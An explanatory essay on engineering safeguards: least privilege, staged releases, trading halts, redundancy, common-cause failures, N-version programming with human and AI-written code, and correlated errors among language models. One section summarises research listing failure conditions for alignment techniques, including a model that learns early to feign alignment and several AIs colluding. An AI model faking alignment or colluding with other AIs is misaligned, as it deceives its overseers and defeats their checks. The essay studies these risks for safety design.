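People and programs can do damage even when nothing has broken, for instance when someone makes a mistake or a thief uses a stolen password. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the classic defence, least privilege. An administrator gives each user and program only the permissions needed for the job, and the system checks every request and refuses any that those permissions don't cover. If a program that prints invoices can read the customer list but not change it, neither a bug in that program nor an intruder who takes it over can corrupt the list.

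Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended locks that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open them. One of their examples was a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. In a launch centre for American Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to work both.

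The two principles depend on each other. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* uses the example of a hypothetical laboratory with two chemicals that explode when mixed. Putting a different person in charge of each chemical helps only if the cupboards are locked, because otherwise anyone could take both.

Two-person control works best against a rogue individual. It does much less against an error that both people share, since two officers with the same training will probably respond the same way to the same false order. It also applies only where it is required, and an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Such controls slow down ordinary work, which tempts people to share passwords or prop doors open. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely use it correctly.

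### Loose coupling

Engineers loosen the coupling between parts by putting barriers, delays or spare capacity between them, so that trouble in one part spreads slowly or not at all. Software often tightens coupling, because one company can change millions of computers at once.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file describing new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file required its Falcon security program to check a 21st item of data, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February, but earlier files accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon had never tried to read it. The software that checked new files didn't detect the problem because it was designed as if Falcon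 would supply all 21.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that ran critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the damage had already spread around the world, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

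In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines, watches them for a while, and then either moves on to a larger group or, if something goes wrong, withdraws the update. CrowdStrike concluded in its analysis that it should have released such files this way. A machine with the faulty file crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of notification, so the company would probably have noticed the problem quickly in the first group. If that group had contained one in every thousand of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, without anyone needing to know about the missing item beforehand.

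A staged release catches only faults that cause failures early in the rollout. The mismatch had reached customers five months before the crash, but staging the release of that version would not have exposed it because nothing had yet triggered it.

Falcon could crash the whole computer because part of it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the accident also raised a question about least privilege. Tony Anscombe of ESET, a rival security company, told CIO Dive that the severity would probably have been very different if the process had run outside the kernel. CrowdStrike defends kernel access, saying it lets Falcon see activity across the whole system, block malicious programs and start before they do. It also thinks Windows needs significant further work before a robust security product could work without that access. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025)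 announced a first test version of Windows features that would let security companies move their products out of the kernel. Microsoft also required companies in its security partner programme to release updates gradually.

### Negative feedback

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge deck tore apart because its movement drew in energy for more movement, which is positive feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as sweating does when a person gets too hot. To use it, a designer chooses something to measure, sets a limit and connects a response that brings the measurement back within that limit. The response depends only on the measurement, so it works whatever caused the change.

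Stock exchanges halt trading to limit the damage from sharp falls in prices. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. Many investors were following computer programs that sold as prices fell, and their selling helped to push prices down further. American exchanges then agreed on market-wide halts. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. The pause gives investors time to find out what has happened and buyers time to appear.

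A short halt seems to have helped in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the US market regulators' joint report, a Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American share trading halted on four days, and the fall did not reach the 13% limit on any of them. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows what prices would have done without a pause.

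A trading halt can also cause the fall it is meant to stop. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that traders who fear being shut out of the market may sell early as prices approach the limit that triggers a halt. China's experience in January 2016 fits this "magnet effect". Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and that evening the regulator suspended the rules.

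Chinese shares were already under pressure, so the halts may not have caused all of the fall. But once prices had fallen by 5%, traders had only two percentage points left before they lost the chance to sell that day. The limits in the American system are at least six points apart. The evidence is better for brief pauses with widely spaced limits than for trading halts in general.

### Transparency

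Automatic safeguards don't cover everything, so someone may have to step in. That person needs to see the system's actual condition and what the safeguards have already done early enough to act.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, and when it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the reactor core. The operators believed that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and correctly, and the core partly melted.

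A control panel should show a valve's measured position as well as the command sent to it. Kletz recommends see-through tanks for some liquids, so that operators can check the level without relying on an instrument. Leveson advises that monitors should be independent of the equipment they check, and that a safeguard that stops a machine should report the stop and its cause. She warns that this independence is hard to achieve, because a monitor's designers may make the same false assumptions as the machine's designers.

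More information can also make things worse. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. People also stop noticing warnings that sound too often or for too long.

### What the principles share

None of these principles requires the designer to know which failure will occur, because they act on things many failures have in common, such as the amount of poison in a tank, the pressure in a brake pipe or the number of computers that have received a new file. Gutfraind and Bier point to a catalogue of more than 100 such strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields, and recommend them particularly for new technologies with little data. They expect methods based on probabilities to become more useful, and perhaps more cost-effective, as data accumulate.

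Designers still have to decide which outcomes count as safe. A feature that is safe in one emergency can be dangerous in another, and then the principles conflict.

### When principles conflict

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not force open. If both pilots of an Airbus A320 lose consciousness, cabin crew can enter an emergency code that unlocks the door after a short delay. But in case a hijacker has obtained the code, a pilot can refuse the request with a switch that also disables the keypad for several minutes.

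On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. The captain could not break down the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, and all 150 people on board died.

The cockpit door restricted access, in line with the principle of least privilege, but it also left one person in sole control and kept out anyone who could intervene. Any switch that lets a pilot lock out a hijacker can also be used against a colleague. In response, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that at least two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times. This adds some separation of duties without weakening the door, although a flight attendant might not be able to stop a determined pilot. The regulator relaxed its advice in 2016, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule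 in 2017.

Security measures can also keep staff from repairing an accidental failure. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a failure across its network could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. Emergency routes existed, but only a handful of people could use them. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and in April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using it. Repairs should now be faster, but the company also has more access routes to secure.

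Loose coupling can also conflict with a quick response to danger. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in widely used web software. Cloudflare (2025) describes how its engineers released the main change gradually but found that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They turned the tool off through a separate system that updated every server within seconds. The kill switch they used had worked several times before, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

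Cloudflare had built that system to be fast so that it could react quickly to trouble. The same speed helped end the outage, since service returned about a minute after engineers reversed the change. CrowdStrike likewise sent out its files quickly because customers wanted protection from new attacks as soon as possible. Microsoft met with security companies about the CrowdStrike crash, and its subsequent *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) concluded that they had to provide both resilience and fast-changing protection.

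Cloudflare now releases most changes to its settings in stages and automatically reverses them if something goes wrong. Where it has divided its network by type of customer, it updates free users first. How long each stage should last depends on the threat. Waiting an hour does little harm if attackers need days to exploit a weakness, but it could do a great deal of harm if they are already exploiting it.

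## How much safety do redundancy and extra layers add?

Any one safeguard can fail, or may not suit the emergency that occurs, so engineers rarely rely on just one. Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job. Defence in depth means having several different protections, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nuclear plants use both. Ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material, metal tubes enclose the pellets, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel. If a pump that sends cooling water to the fuel stops, another can take over.

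The psychologist James Reason pictured such protections as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. In Reason's version, the holes open, close and move as equipment wears out or tired staff skip a check. This explains how a plant can run for years with weaknesses in every layer and no accident. But the picture doesn't show how likely the holes are to line up, which mostly determines the value of an extra layer.

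### Multiplying small chances

Suppose a dangerous fault has to get past three layers of protection, and each layer misses 10% of faults. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. A single layer would have to be a hundred times better to do as well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, take the same reasoning further. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10 billion times. But if the ten always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing.

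Most real systems fall somewhere in between, because of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several protections together. Engineers often estimate their effect with the beta-factor model. It splits each layer's failures into a share β that comes from a cause common to all the layers and a remainder that is independent. If each layer fails with probability q, the probability that all n layers fail is approximately

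βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

If each of three layers fails 10% of the time (q = 0.1) and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the shared cause disables all three layers 1% of the time. Independent failures disable all three another 0.09³, or about 0.07%, of the time. In total about 1.1% of faults get through, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent.

| Number of layers | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if a tenth of failures are shared |
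|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The second layer helps a lot and the third helps a little, but no number of further layers brings the chance that all of them fail below 1%. Someone with three layers would therefore gain more safety by working on the shared cause than by adding layers. Halving β to 5% would cut the chance from 1.07% to 0.59%, while adding seven more layers would cut it only to 1.00%.

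The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that all the layers are alike and that a shared cause disables every one of them, whereas a real cause might stop two pumps out of three. Nuclear analysts therefore often use models with separate probabilities for two layers failing together, three failing together and so on, which they estimate from operating records. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as a middle way between giving redundancy full credit and giving it none. Full credit hides real risks from a plant's operators, but with no credit they can't work out which safety investments are worth the money.

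When failures can share a cause, one failure also raises the estimated chance of another. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. Normally, the chance that the second pump won't start is 0.1%. If the first pump has failed for an unknown reason, that chance is about 10%. The risk-monitoring software that Bäckström and colleagues describe raises its risk estimate in this way when an operator reports a failure that might affect similar equipment. The estimate falls again once the other pumps pass a test.

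Mistakes in operation and maintenance account for a large part of the common-cause failures in an international database, according to Bäckström and colleagues. Having three engines protects an aircraft very well against a worn bearing in one of them, but very little against a maintenance mistake repeated on all three. On 5 May 1983, a three-engined Eastern Air Lines jet took off from Miami after mechanics had fitted a part of the oil system to every engine without its rubber seals, and all three engines leaked oil. The crew shut one down and turned back. The other two then stopped, but the crew restarted the first in time to land, and all 172 people on board survived.

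### Goldsboro and Fukushima

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. As one bomb fell, the break-up pulled out rods that normally come out when a crew drops the bomb on purpose. The bomb's parachute opened, and it went through several of the steps that lead to detonation. It didn't explode, because a switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe".

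Parker Jones, a supervisor of weapon safety work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969. He counted four safety devices on the bomb. One was not effective in the air and the break-up defeated two others, leaving only the switch. Jones thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have set the switch to "arm". Searchers found the other bomb's switch pointing to "arm", although the impact had apparently moved it.

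Defence in depth worked at Goldsboro, since the last safeguard, a switch, held after others had failed. But the bomb's four safeguards gave less protection than four independent ones would have. Some of them responded to signs of a deliberate drop, and an aircraft that breaks apart produces many of the same signs. The switch was valuable because it depended on a decision by the crew instead. One success is also little evidence of how often such a switch would hold.

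Fifty years later, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down and the generators started, as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the site, which had defences for about 6 metres. The water flooded basements that held most of the generators, much of the switchgear that distributed their power, and many of the backup batteries. Two generators stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. The cores of the three reactors that had been running melted.

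If each generator failed independently once in 100 attempts, a set of 12 would fail together once in 10²⁴ attempts. That figure doesn't apply to a flood, which can disable several generators at once. The plant's generators were separate enough to protect it from a blocked fuel line or a worn part in one of them, but not from sea water. Whether generators fail independently always depends on the threat, so an engineer can't establish independence by counting them.

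One generator did keep supplying power. It used air instead of sea water for cooling and stood on slightly higher ground in a separate building. It served reactor 6, and the staff also used it to help cool reactor 5. Both reactors were easier to save because they had shut down for inspection before the earthquake. Even so, this generator did more for them than the other 12 combined, because its cooling and location were different. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but it had not built new defences by the time of the disaster.

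### Programs that fail together

Physical hazards such as flooding don't cause software faults, so some engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail almost independently. N-version programming runs several such programs and uses the majority answer. Testing can't confirm independence at the reliability that aviation demands, but an experiment can settle the question at lower levels of reliability.

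Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which read simulated radar data, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

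The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. From each program's own failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated P₀, the chance that no program fails on a given test, and P₁, the chance that exactly one does. If failures were independent, the chance that two or more fail would be

1 − P₀ − P₁

which comes to about 126 tests in a million. In fact, two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

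The students had not copied from each other, since the common faults the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. One of the most experienced programmers, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes.

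People who never meet can fail together because some problems are harder than others for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, for a builder who sometimes leaves a flaw and a checker who sometimes misses it:

P(flaw escapes) = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from one task to the next. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder leaves flaws in 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, and the checker misses 2% of the flaws in easy tasks and 18% of those in hard ones. Both rates average 10%, so if the failures were independent, a flaw would escape in 1% of tasks. The true figure is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², or 1.64%. If the checker had the opposite weaknesses, missing 18%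 of the flaws in easy tasks and 2% of those in hard ones, the figure would be 0.36%, which is lower than if the failures were independent.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment, objecting that it used classroom programmers, a small problem, no rigorous development method and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had lower failure rates than those in the critics' published experiments, and that the critics had never tested whether programs failed independently. A later NASA study of 20 programs tested for independence and also rejected it, and one of the critics was on the team. The objection about size is fair, since the programs had only a few hundred lines each. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem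 they had studied.

The reply also contains a result in favour of voting. Single programs failed on average about 700 times in a million tests, while groups of three that voted failed about 40 times, a 17-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed only about once in a million tests, given the programs' individual failure rates.

### The same experiment with AI agents

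N-version programming remained rare partly because few customers will pay to have a program written three times. AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more tests.

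More than half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two conditions that check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, flat triangle.

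Using a different programming language gave little protection against shared failures. Among all pairs of programs written in different languages, there were 146 in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests.

When Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

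Much of the fall in the average comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Two sound programs easily outvote such a program, but a longer acceptance test would also have caught it, since it failed about once in every 100 tests. Voting could not remove the mistake about circles when two of the three programs shared it, and such groups failed up to 419 times. By the rule of three, catching a fault that rare would take about 7,000 tests instead of 200.

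The two experiments, 40 years apart, both indicate that multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs cannot justify a claim of extreme reliability. They also indicate that voting can still be worth having, because it removes mistakes that only one program makes. It is harder to say whether voting is the best use of the money. Knight and Leveson complained that almost nobody had compared it with spending the same effort on better testing or on mathematical proofs of correctness.

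### Do different language models make different mistakes?

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting on a wider range of problems and found a smaller benefit. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Letting five of the remaining programs vote raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt, for instance to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

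Programs that seemed to fail in different ways often shared an underlying fault. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

No combination of models did better than the best model by itself. Voting among programs from the strongest pair scored 97%, while the better model of that pair scored 98% alone. A developer who already knows which version is best has little reason to let worse ones outvote it. Voting makes more sense when nobody can tell in advance which version will be wrong.

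Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard with more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but so did some with no known connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

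When one AI model checks another, it adds less protection than its own accuracy suggests. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it would have given too. Graders sometimes overrated models from their own company by even more.

The studies disagree about whether better models fail in more similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, while a multiple-choice question leaves few ways to be wrong. Some official answers on multiple-choice leaderboards are also mistaken, so good models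 that answer those questions correctly are counted as sharing an error. Neither study covers the most capable models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether AI systems that check each other will become more or less independent as they improve.

### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. No known technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe by itself, so researchers and companies increasingly talk of combining several, an approach called defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to see whether they would fail in the same conditions.

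Three of the seven rely on feedback during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI judges the answers against written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The other four work differently:

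- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for AIs to solve, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined results.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

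Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions that might defeat many techniques at once. A technique may cost so much that developers won't use it. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it is aligned. Several AIs may collude. In "emergent misalignment", training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Checking an answer may be about as hard as producing it. Good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. In the table, × marks a technique that the condition could defeat and ? marks an unclear case.

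| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | | × | × | | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | | | × | | | | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | | ? | | | |
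| Iterated amplification | × | | | | | | × |

The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Using all three is a little like adding more generators to the same basement. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but are expensive. Dung and Mai call both promising but doubt that private companies would pay for them and risk falling behind. Representation engineering is cheap and avoids most of the weaknesses too, but a model that learned early to deceive might trick it. Debate could expose that kind of deception but has most of the other weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore see a potentially large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering, if the two prove compatible, because the only weakness they list for both is poor carry-over. That weakness could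 defeat six of the seven techniques, so they regard it as one of the most pressing research problems.

Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on arguments about how the techniques should work rather than on measurements. A cross means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition. Two crosses in a column could stand for a 1% chance and a 90% chance, and two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions, so the table can't give a value for β.

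Some entries in the table are also doubtful, because the paper's discussion is less favourable to two of the techniques than the table is. The discussion describes iterated amplification as possibly open to deception and collusion, and it counts very high capability as a weakness for Scientist AI. Dung and Mai deliberately looked for general conditions that could affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely to appear. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which work differently from training, so a company's full set of safeguards may overlap less than these seven techniques do. The table is most useful as a warning against judging safety by the number of techniques, and as a list of overlaps for experimenters to check.

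### How engineers obtain diversity

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for causes that could disable several parts together and then changing the design. The simplest change is to put distance between the parts. After the Fukushima disaster, American nuclear plants bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where a flood or earthquake was less likely to destroy them all, and set up two national depots with more equipment. Maintenance tasks can also be separated. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft far from any airport generally avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit.

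A more thorough method is to make the protections work on different principles. Many reactors can stop the nuclear reaction either by inserting solid rods or by injecting a liquid that absorbs neutrons, so a bent rod channel doesn't disable both. Sizewell B in Britain has a computerised protection system and a second that uses magnetic circuits and no software. A programming mistake can't affect the second system, although both would be flawed if the engineers had misunderstood when the reactor needs to shut down.

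Designers can also use two programs to detect errors rather than outvote them. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's flap and slat control system, which ran two programs on different processors. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Nobody has to work out which program is right, so any error in only one program leads to a safe stop. This arrangement causes some unnecessary stops and works only where stopping is safe. It also can't catch an error that both programs make in the same way.

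For software that AI writes, Ghanem recommends adding different kinds of checks rather than more models of the same kind. A second company's model has probably learned from much of the same public code as the first, so it may share its errors. Tools that apply fixed rules and mathematical proofs don't depend on that training, although each covers only certain kinds of fault. Where developers do use a model as a second check, the results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest using a different model, not just a different prompt.

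Ghanem also proposes measuring independence for each pair of builder and checker by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. If it misses 30% of the builder's flaws but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the checker is much weaker protection against this builder than its general record suggests. A ratio near 1 would mean the two fail independently. Nobody has yet measured this across AI systems that write, defend and attack the same software, and Ghanem presents the claim that they fail together as a hypothesis.

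Each extra safeguard also adds parts and connections, which Charles Perrow thought could cause accidents of their own. Using different programs does not correct a mistake in the specification they all follow. If the specification sets the wrong limit, every version can implement it perfectly, and comparing them will not reveal the error. Ghanem therefore leaves the decision about what the system should do to a person who is responsible for it.

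## How do organisations turn safe designs into accidents?

A gap in a specification probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The lander was meant to descend on a parachute, drop free and brake with 12 small engines until its legs touched the ground. It turned its antenna away from Earth before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had chosen not to have it send data during the descent. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), there was little doubt that the engines had shut down too early, although the lack of data left other causes possible.

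Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down. But the jolt of the legs unfolding, about 1,500 metres up, could also briefly trigger a sensor. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always count as a touchdown. When engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice at Martian temperatures, the longest false signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds.

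The software could not shut down the engines until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. At that height it checked whether any sensor was wrongly showing a touchdown. None was, because the jolt had ended about a minute earlier. But the old record of a touchdown was still in memory, so the software stopped the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

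√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

or about nine times the planned speed. Engineers fixed the fault in the next lander's software with one line of code that clears the old record.

No part had broken, just as none had in the English chemical reactor that froze its controls. The sensors reacted normally to a jolt, the engines shut down on command, and the software met the written requirements given to its programmers. Having three sensors meant that one dead sensor could not leave the engines running, but it also made this accident more likely because each leg was another possible source of a false signal. If each leg had a 50% chance of recording a false touchdown, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

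### How the warnings got lost

The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. The JPL Special Review Board found that this requirement was missing from the document the programmers worked from, and that nobody tested for it. The requirement also didn't mention false signals, so a reader could not tell what it was for.

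The project then missed several chances to find the fault. A test on 16 June 1997 showed false signals from the legs. Two weeks later reviewers went through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the software running, but the sensors were miswired because of a mistake in a drawing, so they showed nothing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the feet to check that the sensors worked, but they didn't unfold the legs again.

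After NASA lost the lander's sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. They listed a premature touchdown signal, but were reassured by a description of the software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin. An engineer discovered the fault after the lander was lost, when a test of the next lander showed that pressing the "touchdown" button too early and letting go still made the engines cut out.

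Money explains much of this. NASA wanted the lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which had been much cheaper than earlier missions. Many of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. Many key technical areas had only one engineer, with no colleague to check the work. At JPL, a team of about ten people oversaw the project. The decision not to transmit data during the descent left future missions with few clues about what had gone wrong. The board therefore called it "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one".

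### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats such a loss as a failure to control the system. The lander had to keep its engines running until it reached the ground, and nothing in the design or the organisation ensured this. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson wanted an explanation that would "go beyond assigning blame" and cover social and organisational causes as well as technical ones.

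The basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an agency, chooses commands based on its model of the process it controls. Equipment or people carry out the commands, and sensors or reports update the model. On the lander, the controller was the software, the process was the descent, and the model included the stored record of whether a leg had touched the ground.

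A controller can cause an accident in four ways:

- It doesn't give a command that safety requires. If the software had never stopped the engines, they might have tipped the lander over on the ground.
- It gives a command that creates a danger, such as firing the engines on one side of a level lander.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The lander's engines had to stop, but not 40 metres up.
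- It ends an action too soon or continues it too long, for instance by braking too briefly to slow the lander down.

A dangerous command is often reasonable given the controller's model of the system, but the model is wrong. Stopping a lander's engines, for example, is correct only if it has landed. Analysts can therefore ask what error in the model would lead to each dangerous command, and how that error could arise. This is the idea behind STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. According to the *STPA Primer*, STPA also finds causes in which no component fails.

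STAMP applies the same loop to organisations. A legislature controls a regulator through laws and budgets, the regulator controls companies through rules and inspections, companies control their managers and staff, and operators control the machine. Each level also needs accurate reports from below. In the lander project, reviewers raised many of the right concerns, but managers usually accepted Lockheed Martin's assurances and closed them without an independent technical check. This left JPL with an outdated picture of the project, just as the software had an outdated record of the legs.

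The theory's breadth is also a weakness, because almost any accident could count as "inadequate control" once it has happened, so the label alone explains little. STAMP is most useful when it helps analysts identify a particular missing rule or report that someone could have supplied before the accident.

### Drift towards a boundary nobody can see

A control structure that works on the first day can weaken later. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how this happens. He pictured daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation runs out of money; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can do; and beyond the third, an accident happens. Managers cut costs to keep work away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to keep it away from the second. Both pressures tend to move work towards the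 third.

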